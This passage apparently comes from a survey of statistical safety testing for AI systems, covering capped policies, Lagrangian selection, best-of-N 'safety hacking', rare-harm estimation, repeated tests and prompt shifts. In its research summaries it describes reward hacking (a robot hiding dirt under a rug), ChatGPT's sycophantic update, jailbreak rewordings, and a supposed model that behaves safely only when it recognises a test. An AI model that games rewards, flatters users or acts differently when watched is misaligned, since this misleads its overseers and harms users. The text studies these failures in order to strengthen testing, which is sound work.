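The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic test function scored them. Some combinations of symbols were infeasible, like proteins that a laboratory cannot produce. The researchers trained the model over 20 rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences. Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. The researchers could control this share by adjusting the cap, and the scores still improved.

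Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. These limits were loose, since even a 60% limit allows most sequences to be infeasible, and an infeasible sequence here wasted an evaluation but harmed no one. The result suggests that a loose limit can make a search more efficient, but it is weak evidence that a strict limit on harm would also improve performance.

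A further experiment compared the cap with hand-tuning the parameter that controls how randomly an existing optimisation method chooses points. The method searched a two-dimensional space in which some points were infeasible, and at most 40% of its choices were allowed to be infeasible. It exceeded this limit at all three parameter settings tested, while the capped version stayed well below it and found solutions that were about as good or slightly better.

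### What the method requires

The user must start with a policy whose true harm is within the limit. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement, because any existing policy with an acceptable level of risk will do. But someone has to show that the risk is acceptable, for example with a safety test. The safe policy must also sometimes give the kinds of reply the company hopes to allow. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe, but it gives every other reply a probability of zero, so the capped policy would refuse every request too.

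The loss must have a known maximum. With a limit of 0.05 and a maximum loss of 1, even a perfectly safe policy needs at least 19 calibration examples to pass. If a single reply could cause a loss of 100, the policy would need at least 1,999. The method corrects for the change in policy, but users must still ask similar questions and a given reply must remain as harmful as before.

The system also has to calculate the probability of each complete reply under both policies, which a company that rents a model may not be able to do. For long replies, these probabilities can be very different because small differences at each token multiply. If the optimised policy is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 tokens in a reply, the ratio for the whole reply is about 17,000. With a cap near 1, the system would almost always reject that reply. The language model experiment used sequences of only 32 symbols,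 so it doesn't show how well the cap would work on a chatbot's full replies.

Some methods need only replies sampled from the original model. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes one that controls the risk of a language model's output. Its guarantee for finite calibration data applies to a distribution estimated from the samples. As the number of samples grows, this approaches a guarantee for the intended distribution.

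### Selecting replies with a calibrated weight

A company without a suitable safe policy can draw several replies and use a cost model to help choose one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, adapt the Lagrangian method for this purpose. Their method, LARA, returns the reply with the highest value of

reward − λ × cost

Suppose one reply has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and another has a reward of 6 and a cost of −2. LARA ranks the first reply higher when λ = 0 and the second higher when λ is above 0.29. A harmful reply can still rank first if its reward is high enough. With λ = 0.6, the reply with a cost of 5 would rank above the other if its reward were above 10.2. A filter could instead discard every reply with a positive cost before ranking the rest by reward.

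The researchers chose λ using 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. In their mathematical model, the average cost can only fall as λ rises, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. The search reuses the same replies for every value of λ and requires no retraining of the chatbot. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B when the system chose among 20 replies:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
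|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The method met every achievable limit. But meeting a limit of −4.50 instead of −4.25 required a λ ten times larger, and no value of λ was enough for −5.00. The method only selects among replies that the model produces, so it cannot meet a limit that requires better ones.

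Like Safe RLHF, LARA limits only the average cost, so individual replies can still be harmful. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) reports that selection methods with a Lagrangian penalty could fail its safety constraints on individual tasks even when their average cost was reasonable.

LARA also does not bound the probability of exceeding the limit. Chittepu and colleagues prove only that, with enough data, the estimated λ is probably close to the ideal one. As a precaution, they used a λ from the upper end of its estimated range. The ideal λ is exact only for a particular distribution over replies, which choosing the best of 20 only approximates. The measured costs are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the limit holds. For methods that steer the model one token at a time, the researchers call λ a heuristic.

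Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* that drawing more replies can amplify errors in the score. One of their rules chooses the selection policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over the original model. They call this a no-harm guarantee, but it protects against a fall in expected reward and does not limit the share of harmful replies.

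LARA's results also depended on which models rated the replies. On 1,024 test prompts, separate reward and cost models rated the selected replies as highly harmful with λ = 0 and much less harmful with λ = 0.6, while GPT-4o-mini gave similar harmlessness ratings at both values. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single rating of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. But its harmlessness ratings rose with λ for the methods that steer individual tokens, so it is also possible that selecting whole replies lowered the cost scores more than it reduced harm.

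## When the measure of harm is wrong

A Seldonian guarantee covers only g, the harm measure the user supplied. As Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prevent harms the user never considered. In their main diabetes experiment, for example, the harm measure counted only low blood sugar, so the algorithm could keep its guarantee while increasing the time the patient spent with high blood sugar.

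### Harms without a measure

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

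OpenAI staff had already discussed sycophancy, but none of the company's deployment tests measured it, so running those tests on more conversations would not have detected it.

Optimisation can also make an omitted harm worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

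Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at 6.8. The total is then 17.6. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement may first raise the total to 20, with all four at 5. But it ends with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

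If the designers add a constraint that keeps diversity at 5 or above, the final total is 17.2. This is better than the result without the constraint, but well-being still falls to zero and the total is still lower than at the start.

A longer list of constraints would help, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that developers could not make it long enough for a sufficiently capable system. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes, whether written by hand or learned from data. Under their conditions, an objective that avoids catastrophe must contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. The argument also applies to rules that forbid particular outcomes, because such rules can be part of the objective. The theorem assumes a system that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy, so it is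 a weak guide to how less capable systems behave. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes.

### A cost model with a blind spot

A developer may know about a harm and still measure it badly. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a limit of zero on harm. The system learns from a cost model that predicts harm, but the model's training data contained no examples of the unsafe event.

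| Action | Reward | True harm | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the developer uses the Lagrangian method and updates the multiplier λ with the true harm. The policy takes the unsafe action, so λ rises in every round. But training multiplies λ by the harm the cost model predicts, which is zero for both actions. The unsafe action therefore scores 1 and the safe action scores 0, however large λ becomes. The developer can at least notice that λ keeps growing. If the developer also uses the cost model to update λ, λ stays at zero and the constraint appears to hold.

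If the cost model misses a harm completely, the penalty does not apply to it. Even a safety filter that misses very few harmful outputs can fail badly if the system searches through enough outputs to find the ones it misses.

### Safety hacking

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a common way of choosing a chatbot's reply:

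1. Sample N responses to the prompt.
2. Discard those that a learned filter classifies as unsafe.
3. Return the remaining response with the highest score from a learned reward model.

If no response passes the filter, the system returns nothing. Safety hacking occurs when the system returns an unsafe response that passes the filter.

Wachi and colleagues separate two causes: contamination, where some unsafe responses pass the filter, and amplification, where the reward model then scores them higher than the safe ones. A larger N gives the system more safe responses to choose from, but also more unsafe ones that could get the highest score.

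The result depends on how often each kind of response gets a very high score. For any score t, let

Ψ_safe(t) = Pr(a response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t)

Ψ_unsafe(t) = Pr(a response is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t)

The researchers prove that, for every t,

Pr(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − Ψ_safe(t))ᴺ − (1 − Ψ_safe(t) − Ψ_unsafe(t))ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no safe response both passes and scores above t. The second is the probability that no response, safe or unsafe, does both. The difference is the probability that at least one unsafe response passes and scores above t but no safe one does, in which case the system must return an unsafe response.

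Suppose that 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. Setting t at the highest score that a safe response can get makes Ψ_safe zero and Ψ_unsafe 0.01. The bound becomes 1 − 0.99ᴺ:

| Number of samples N | Probability of returning an unsafe response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The unsafe responses don't need to outscore every safe one. A second theorem shows that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if there is a sequence of thresholds t_N for which

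N·Ψ_safe(t_N) → 0 and N·Ψ_unsafe(t_N) → ∞

Each product is the expected number of responses of that kind above the threshold. The condition means that, as N grows, the developer could keep raising the threshold so that the expected number of safe responses above it approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones keeps growing. In statistical terms, the unsafe responses have the heavier upper tail.

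The filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the risk. In another of their examples, unsafe responses that pass the filter make up a share ε of all samples and always get the highest score. About ln(1/δ)/ε samples are then enough for safety hacking to occur with probability 1 − δ. If ε is 0.1%, the probability reaches 95% at about 3,000 samples.

This matters for the safety test of a Seldonian algorithm. Suppose a company has people check 1,000 single responses from the chatbot with the 1% harm rate. The chatbot will almost certainly pass a test with a 5% limit. If the company then deploys a system that returns the best of 100 responses, the harm rate will be at least 63%. The company needs to test the complete system, and it cannot use the filter to measure harm. Every response the system returns has passed the filter, so the measured harm rate would be zero however large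 the sample.

### Experiments on safety hacking

The researchers first simulated three kinds of response. Safe responses that pass the filter make up 39% of samples, unsafe ones that pass make up 1%, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe responses and 0.2 for the unsafe ones that pass. The learned reward adds random error to the true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe responses and 1.0 for the unsafe ones that pass.

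With one sample, 2.3% of the returned responses were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. A typical unsafe response scores lower than a typical safe one, but the highest scores come from the unsafe group because its errors are larger. About 5% of the unsafe responses score above 1.8, compared with fewer than one in three million of the safe ones. Among 8,192 samples, four or five unsafe responses would typically exceed that score, and very probably no safe response would.

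Choosing at random among the responses that passed the filter kept the rate of unsafe responses near its starting level. With the same error of 0.2 for both groups, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 samples. Drawing more samples is therefore harmful only when the reward model's errors favour unsafe responses.

They then tested language models on 714 prompts from three collections designed to provoke harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 256 responses to each prompt, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 served as the filter. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, decided which responses were actually unsafe. The researchers ranked the same responses with two reward models, Beaver, which comes from the Safe RLHF project, and Skywork. The system can return an unsafe response because no safe one passed the filter, or because an unsafe one outscored the safe ones:

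| Reward model | N | Unsafe responses returned | No safe response available | Unsafe response outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

(The percentages leave out cases in which nothing passed the filter, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The filter and the responses were the same in both comparisons, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from the ranking. Beaver gave more of its highest scores to unsafe responses than Skywork did. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, the increase with Beaver was smaller, from 12.1% to 14.8%.

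The increase with Beaver is far smaller than in the simulation. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of reward model can raise or lower the harm rate, but it doesn't show that real systems approach certain failure as N grows. It also relies on the HarmBench classifier, which the researchers do not treat as ground truth. If Beaver favours safe responses that this classifier wrongly labels as unsafe, some of the measured increase is not real.

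### Limiting concentration on high scores

The remedy that Wachi and colleagues study, constrained pessimistic sampling, makes high-scoring responses more likely without always choosing the highest. It gives each response that passes the filter the weight

max(0, (score − cutoff)/width)

and then picks a response at random in proportion to the weights. The developer chooses the width, and the algorithm sets the cutoff so that the weights average 1. Suppose that three responses pass, with scores of 1, 2 and 4. With a width of 1, the top response has an 83% chance of selection. With a width of 4, its chance is 47%. Choosing the highest score would select it every time.

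The method also restricts scores to a fixed range, so one extreme score cannot dominate. No weight can exceed 1 + range/width. In the simulation, scores ran from 0 to 4 and the width was 1, so selection could make a response at most five times as likely as random choice would. Unsafe responses made up 2.5% of those that passed the filter, so at most 12.5% of returned responses could be unsafe, however large N was. The measured rate of unsafe responses stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With a width of only 0.02, the method behaved more like choosing the highest-scoring response, and the rate reached 15% with 8,192 samples.

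A more general theorem covers any way of selecting among the responses that pass:

|Pr(safety hacking) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ))

Here κ is the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter. C measures how far the selection departs from random choice, and equals 1 when there is no departure. Keeping C close to 1 keeps the harm rate close to κ. But the harm rate is still κ when C is 1, because the method has no information about which responses the filter wrongly accepted, and reducing κ requires a better filter.

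Limiting concentration can also make a system less safe. With Skywork and 256 samples, the method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% when choosing the highest-scoring response. Skywork's highest scores went more often to safe responses, so the method lost some of that benefit. In exchange, it reduces the risk for a developer who doesn't know which responses the reward model will favour. The analysis covers only independent samples. Wachi and colleagues suggest that systems which use the scores to guide further attempts may amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

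### Hacking the main reward within the limits

A system can meet every constraint and still hack the reward it maximises, even when the harm measure is correct. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that constrained reinforcement learning prevents violations of the stated constraints but does not correct a faulty reward.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) rewarded a simulated cleaning robot according to a sensor that counts the squares without visible dirt. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. After training on the sensor's reward alone, it hid two pieces of dirt under the rug and put none in the bin. If the robot's owner had also limited collisions with furniture, the robot could have met that limit while still hiding the dirt.

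A constraint can prevent this kind of hacking if it covers every way of exploiting the reward. Osei defined a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt that the robot covers, and 1 more if it is still carrying a piece at the end. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's possession, so

sensor gain = pieces delivered + cost

If a hard constraint keeps the cost at or below K, the number of pieces the robot delivers to the bin must be at least the sensor gain minus K. With a sensor gain of 4 and a K of 1, the robot must deliver at least 3 pieces.

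This guarantee holds only because Osei built the environment and knew both exploits in advance. If the robot could also block the sensor, the equation would fail. The experiment used a fixed penalty instead of a hard limit, along with demonstrations of honest cleaning. The trained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but was still holding a third when time ran out.

Singha proposes giving less weight to a reward when several value estimates disagree about an action, or when the people rating it disagree. This does not require a list of exploits, and it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests with simulated raters. The method relies on large errors in the reward coming with high uncertainty, so it would offer little protection against a mistake that all the estimates and raters share.

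### Checking the measure against people and outcomes

A safety test can show that a measured quantity is within its limit. To conclude that the harm is acceptable, the company also needs evidence that the quantity reflects that harm. In HC-RLHF, for example, Chittepu and colleagues measured harm with their own cost model, so the guarantee applies to that model's scores.

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio language models refuse harmful requests, includes a check of this kind. People and an AI judge labelled the same 500 responses:

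| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge made 14 times as many false alarms as misses. All 43 false alarms were on responses that refused the request and then added harmless material on the same topic. A judge with this bias usually overstates the harm rate, so a model that passes a test based on it is probably safer than the result suggests. But the test will also reject some acceptable models.

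As with a detector of cheating, a company can limit the possible harm rate by adding a bound on the judge's misses to the share of outputs it flags. Three of the 274 responses that the judge rated safe were unsafe. If the 274 were a random sample of such responses from the company's own chatbot, then at 97.5% confidence at most about 3.2% of such responses would be unsafe. If a separate test shows, also at 97.5% confidence, that the judge flags at most 1.5% of outputs, the harm rate as judged by humans is at most about 4.7%. The overall confidence is 95%, because the two 2.5% chances of error add up.

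The calculation applies only to the system that produced the sample. If the company validates the judge on single responses and then uses it to filter 100 candidates, selection may favour the responses that the judge misses. Attacks designed to get around a model's safety training can also make judges much less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with 6,442 human-verified labels of responses to such attacks and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The judges often counted failed attacks as successes, which inflated the reported success rates of attacks that make many attempts.

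Human judgement is itself a proxy for harm. OpenAI's users liked the sycophantic model in the early test, and their ratings had helped make it sycophantic. As Wahi argues, reliable improvement requires evidence independent of the score being optimised. Answers from the same kind of user to the same kind of question are not independent evidence.

Real outcomes can provide stronger evidence. In the diabetes simulation, the harm measure used the patient's blood sugar, which is closely linked to the injury. For a medical chatbot, the company would have to find out what happened to people who followed the chatbot's advice. This would take much longer, and some of them might already have been hurt by then. It might also be hard to tell whether the advice caused the injury.

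Neither kind of validation helps with a harm that has no measure. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. This was the only warning the company had, but it released the update because test users had responded positively. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy to its deployment tests and will block a launch on the basis of testers' impressions even when the measurements look good, although such impressions come with no confidence level.

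## Rare harms, repeated tests and changed conditions

A safety test can give little protection even when it uses the right measure of harm. The harm may be too rare for the available data, the developer may test too many candidates, or conditions may change after the test.

### How many trials a rare harm needs

If each reply from a chatbot is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no harm in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

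upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Limit on the harm rate | Replies needed, none of them harmful |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| One in a thousand | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If the limit is one harmful reply in a thousand and a test of 2,995 replies allows none, a chatbot with half the permitted harm rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time. If the company tests about 17,000 replies instead, it can accept up to ten harmful ones, and the chatbot with half the permitted rate passes about three quarters of the time.

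For a popular product, even one harmful reply in a million may be too many. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a rate of one in a million means 2,500 harmful replies a day. To show at 95% confidence that the average is below one a day, a company would need about 7.5 billion test replies, all harmless, or three days of traffic. People could not label that many, so the company would need an automatic judge, whose errors could easily be more common than the harm.

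### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Safety training makes harmful replies rare but does not necessarily eliminate them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

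They estimated these small probabilities with importance sampling, the reweighting method from the diabetes experiment. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

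In experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It also works best when the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. If the original sometimes gives dangerous medical advice and the unsafe version almost never does, most samples will contain none of it and the estimate will usually be too low. Direct sampling cannot check the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

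Liu and colleagues' method does not need an unsafe version of the model. It has the original model start many replies, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies replies in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look risky, their group has a total weight of 1%. The method might continue 500 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.002%. If five of those copies end in harm and no other reply does, the estimated probability of harm is 0.01%. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

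Both methods estimate the probability of harm for one prompt at a time, but a company needs to know about all the prompts it will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate the probability p that each prompt leads to a harmful reply, convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to how rare such prompts are. If the worst prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000, the line predicts a p of about 1.7% for the worst prompt in 100,000.

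Forecasts for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, based on at most 1,000 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts can warn of a danger but cannot replace a safety test. They also assume that the worst prompts continue the pattern of the ten highest scores, and that the evaluation prompts come from the same source as those in deployment.

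### Repeated attempts

At 95% confidence, an unsafe chatbot passes a safety test at most 5% of the time. If a company tests ten unsafe chatbots, each on fresh data, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The company can keep the total probability of wrongly passing to at most 5% by dividing δ equally among the attempts. With ten attempts, each has a 0.5% probability of wrongly passing. This works even if the attempts are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The extra data needed is modest. For a limit of one in a thousand, a test that allows no failures needs about 3,000 replies for a single attempt, 5,300 for each of ten attempts and 7,600 for each of a hundred.

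A product that receives updates indefinitely has no fixed number of attempts. With a constant 5% for each test, the sum reaches 100% after 20 tests and the guarantee is worthless. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum:

1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/20 + … = 1

With a lifetime δ of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. If no failures occurred, the hundredth test would need only about four times as much data as a single test at 5%. Their method also passes a successful test's share on to the next test, so later tests need less data than this simple schedule implies.

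Dividing δ is unnecessary when one candidate has to meet several limits. Suppose a company has separate limits for ten kinds of harm and accepts a chatbot only if it passes a test for each. An unsafe chatbot breaks at least one limit and passes the test for that limit at most 5% of the time, so it is accepted at most 5% of the time. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, use this argument for updates that must not make a model noticeably worse for any group of users.

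They also warn against releasing an update just because no test has detected harm. In one simulation with 32 groups, the update harmed one of them slightly more than was acceptable. A rule that blocked the update only if there was statistically significant evidence of harm released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance in every group.

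Checking a single test repeatedly as data come in also makes wrongful approval more likely. In a simulation in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), each update changed a model's behaviour on 2% of the inputs it was supposed to leave alone, which was exactly the limit. When the researchers recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five samples and stopped as soon as it passed, they wrongly approved 33% of the updates. Bounds that stay valid however often they are checked prevent this, but need more data. With a limit of 2%, one such bound needs 451 samples with no failures, compared with 149 for an ordinary fixed-size test.

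None of this prevents gradual decline if the limit is relative to the previous version. If each update may raise the harm rate by half a percentage point, ten updates can raise it by five points even if every test is accurate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) discusses this drift. A company can avoid it by setting an absolute limit or comparing every update with the original version.

### Reusing the test data

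Developers can test several candidates on the same held-out data if they choose all the candidates beforehand and divide δ among them. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 100 candidates were all slightly too harmful. Testing each at the full 5% on the same data led to the release of a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials, while dividing δ reduced this to 3.0%.

Dividing δ is not enough if developers use the test results to build the next candidate, because the upper bound on the harm rate is valid only for a candidate that does not depend on the test data. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 80 of 1,000 test prompts, and the company trains it to refuse those 80. It now gives no harmful replies to the same 1,000 prompts, and the calculated upper bound is 0.3%. But if the chatbot has learned to refuse only those 80 prompts, its harm rate on new ones is still about 8%.

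Tangri and Calliess reuse data after a failed test, but only under strict conditions. The developers train each new candidate in a simulator, without using the test data or the earlier results, and the method fixes in advance the share of δ for each test that might use the data. A company can learn from the failures, but then it needs fresh data for the next test.

### When the mix of prompts changes

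HC-RLHF's guarantee holds only while the mix of prompts stays the same, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts which were rare in training may become more common.

Suppose a chatbot's harm rate is 1% on ordinary prompts and 30% on risky ones. If 5% of the test prompts are risky, the overall rate is 2.45%, well within a 5% limit. If risky prompts later make up 20% of the traffic, the rate rises to 6.8%, although the chatbot has not changed.

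*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called Shifty for changes of this kind. It requires the user to know which attribute will change in frequency, and it assumes everything else about each group stays the same. If the user knows the new proportions, Shifty reweights the test data to match them. In the chatbot example, each risky prompt gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each ordinary prompt a weight of 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The weighted average harm then estimates the harm rate after the change, without data from after deployment.

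If the user knows only a range for each proportion, Shifty calculates the upper bound for the worst combination within those ranges. A company that expects between 2% and 20% of prompts to be risky would have to meet the limit at 20%. This chatbot would almost certainly fail to do so, even if the share of risky prompts then stayed at 5%.

Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier because it depends heavily on a few examples. Only about 50 of 1,000 test prompts are risky, but they account for most of the estimated harm. The company would need about ten times as much data to estimate the harm rate after the change as precisely as the rate before it.

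Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and on those of the 43,303 Brazilian students from the earlier experiments. Shifty kept the probability of returning an unfair classifier within the permitted 5% in all the experiments with known shifts. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, which do not account for such shifts, often exceeded that limit. On the census data, Shifty was nearly as accurate as the best alternatives. On the student data, it usually returned No Solution Found under three of the five definitions of fairness. The shift raised one racial group from 0.6% of the students to 30%, so each of its members counted roughly fifty times as much, which probably made the bounds much looser.

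In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues repeated the experiments on Shifty. They confirmed that Shifty reliably met its fairness guarantee but could not confirm the original claim that it loses no accuracy when it has enough data.

Reweighting does not help when the same input starts to lead to a different outcome. Advice about a drug might become dangerous after the manufacturer changes its strength, even if people ask about it as often as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When one system received many more requests outside its scope, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75%. Reweighting restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the right answers changed instead, only fresh labels helped. After a change affecting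 10% of cases, the recalibrated system stopped answering.

The company can also invalidate the test by changing its own product. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), researchers calibrated a model to keep its risk of error below 10%. When they changed the instructions to make the model reason step by step, the risk rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating with examples that used the new instructions lowered it to 6.7%, and a few hundred labelled examples were enough. The company can therefore easily correct for a change of instructions if it knows that it needs to test again.

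### Users who adapt and systems that recognise a test

A safety test treats future prompts as random draws from the same source as the test prompts, but people who want a harmful reply choose theirs deliberately. If a chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful reply to a certain request, someone who repeats the request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Rewording can be much faster. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each harmful question without trying to get around the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% for the most effective version. Once a user finds and shares such a wording, a prompt missing from the test may become common. Reweighting the test results cannot correct for this, because a missing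 prompt has no result to weight.

Developers can include known attacks in the test. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that its guarantees can cover a source of prompts that includes jailbreaks, as long as the source stays the same. But attackers have a reason to change it, especially if the developers publish which attacks they tested.

The assumption can also fail because of the system under test. Suppose a model's harm rate is 0.1% when its input looks like a test and 8% otherwise. It will pass a test with a 5% limit almost every time, and a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1%. This can happen even if the harm measure is accurate and users ask the same things as before. Test prompts taken from real conversations remove some of the cues a model might use to recognise a test. Labelling a random sample of replies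 after deployment measures the harm rate directly, but by then the model may already have harmed some users. A company could limit that harm by first releasing the model to a small share of users.

### When there is no safe fallback

Returning No Solution Found satisfies a Seldonian algorithm's guarantee by definition, but whether that result is acceptable in practice depends on what happens next. Tangri and Calliess keep the existing policy in place when a candidate policy fails, and they require evidence that the first policy is safe.

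Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer who gets No Solution Found could go back to a base model, but that model may be much worse than the rejected candidate. In the RePO experiments, more than half of the responses from a Llama model with only basic fine-tuning had a cost above zero. If the candidate fails because its harm rate is 6% and the limit is 5%, going back to such a model would greatly increase harm. A company could decide not to offer a chatbot at all, but a hospital whose old system has stopped working may not have that choice.

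The fallback can also fail, which adds to the risk. If the algorithm returns nothing in 60% of runs, and the fallback breaks the limit in 10% of those cases, the company uses an unsafe fallback in 6% of runs. The algorithm may return an unsafe policy in up to another 5% of runs. The overall probability of using an unsafe policy can therefore reach 11%, even though the algorithm meets its 95% guarantee.

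Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they set their limits relative to the existing model. That model cannot be worse than itself, so going back to it always meets the limits. Meeting them doesn't show that the model's level of harm is acceptable, and the model may become less safe as users find new attacks. A company therefore needs to keep testing the existing model too.

### Whether penalties avoid these problems

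These conditions limit the guarantee that a constraint offers, but they give little reason to prefer penalties, which face most of the same difficulties. If a rare harm never appears in the training data, the measured penalty for it is zero. A developer who tries seven penalty coefficients and keeps the one that looks best on the same data is also choosing among noisy results. If risky prompts become more common, a model trained with a penalty causes more harm, just as one trained under a constraint does.

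Optimising a penalised objective always returns a policy, which is an advantage when there is no fallback. But if a safety test rejects a candidate and the organisation must still act, it can compare that candidate with its other options and choose the one that seems least harmful, as long as it does not claim that the candidate passed.

A stated guarantee also lets outsiders check the company's work by asking how many replies it tested, how many candidates it tried, where the prompts came from and what it would have done if the test had failed. A company can set a penalty coefficient of 10 without answering any of these questions. Outsiders can also check the assumptions behind a guarantee. Giguere and colleagues warn that theirs may not hold if users specify the wrong range of changes.

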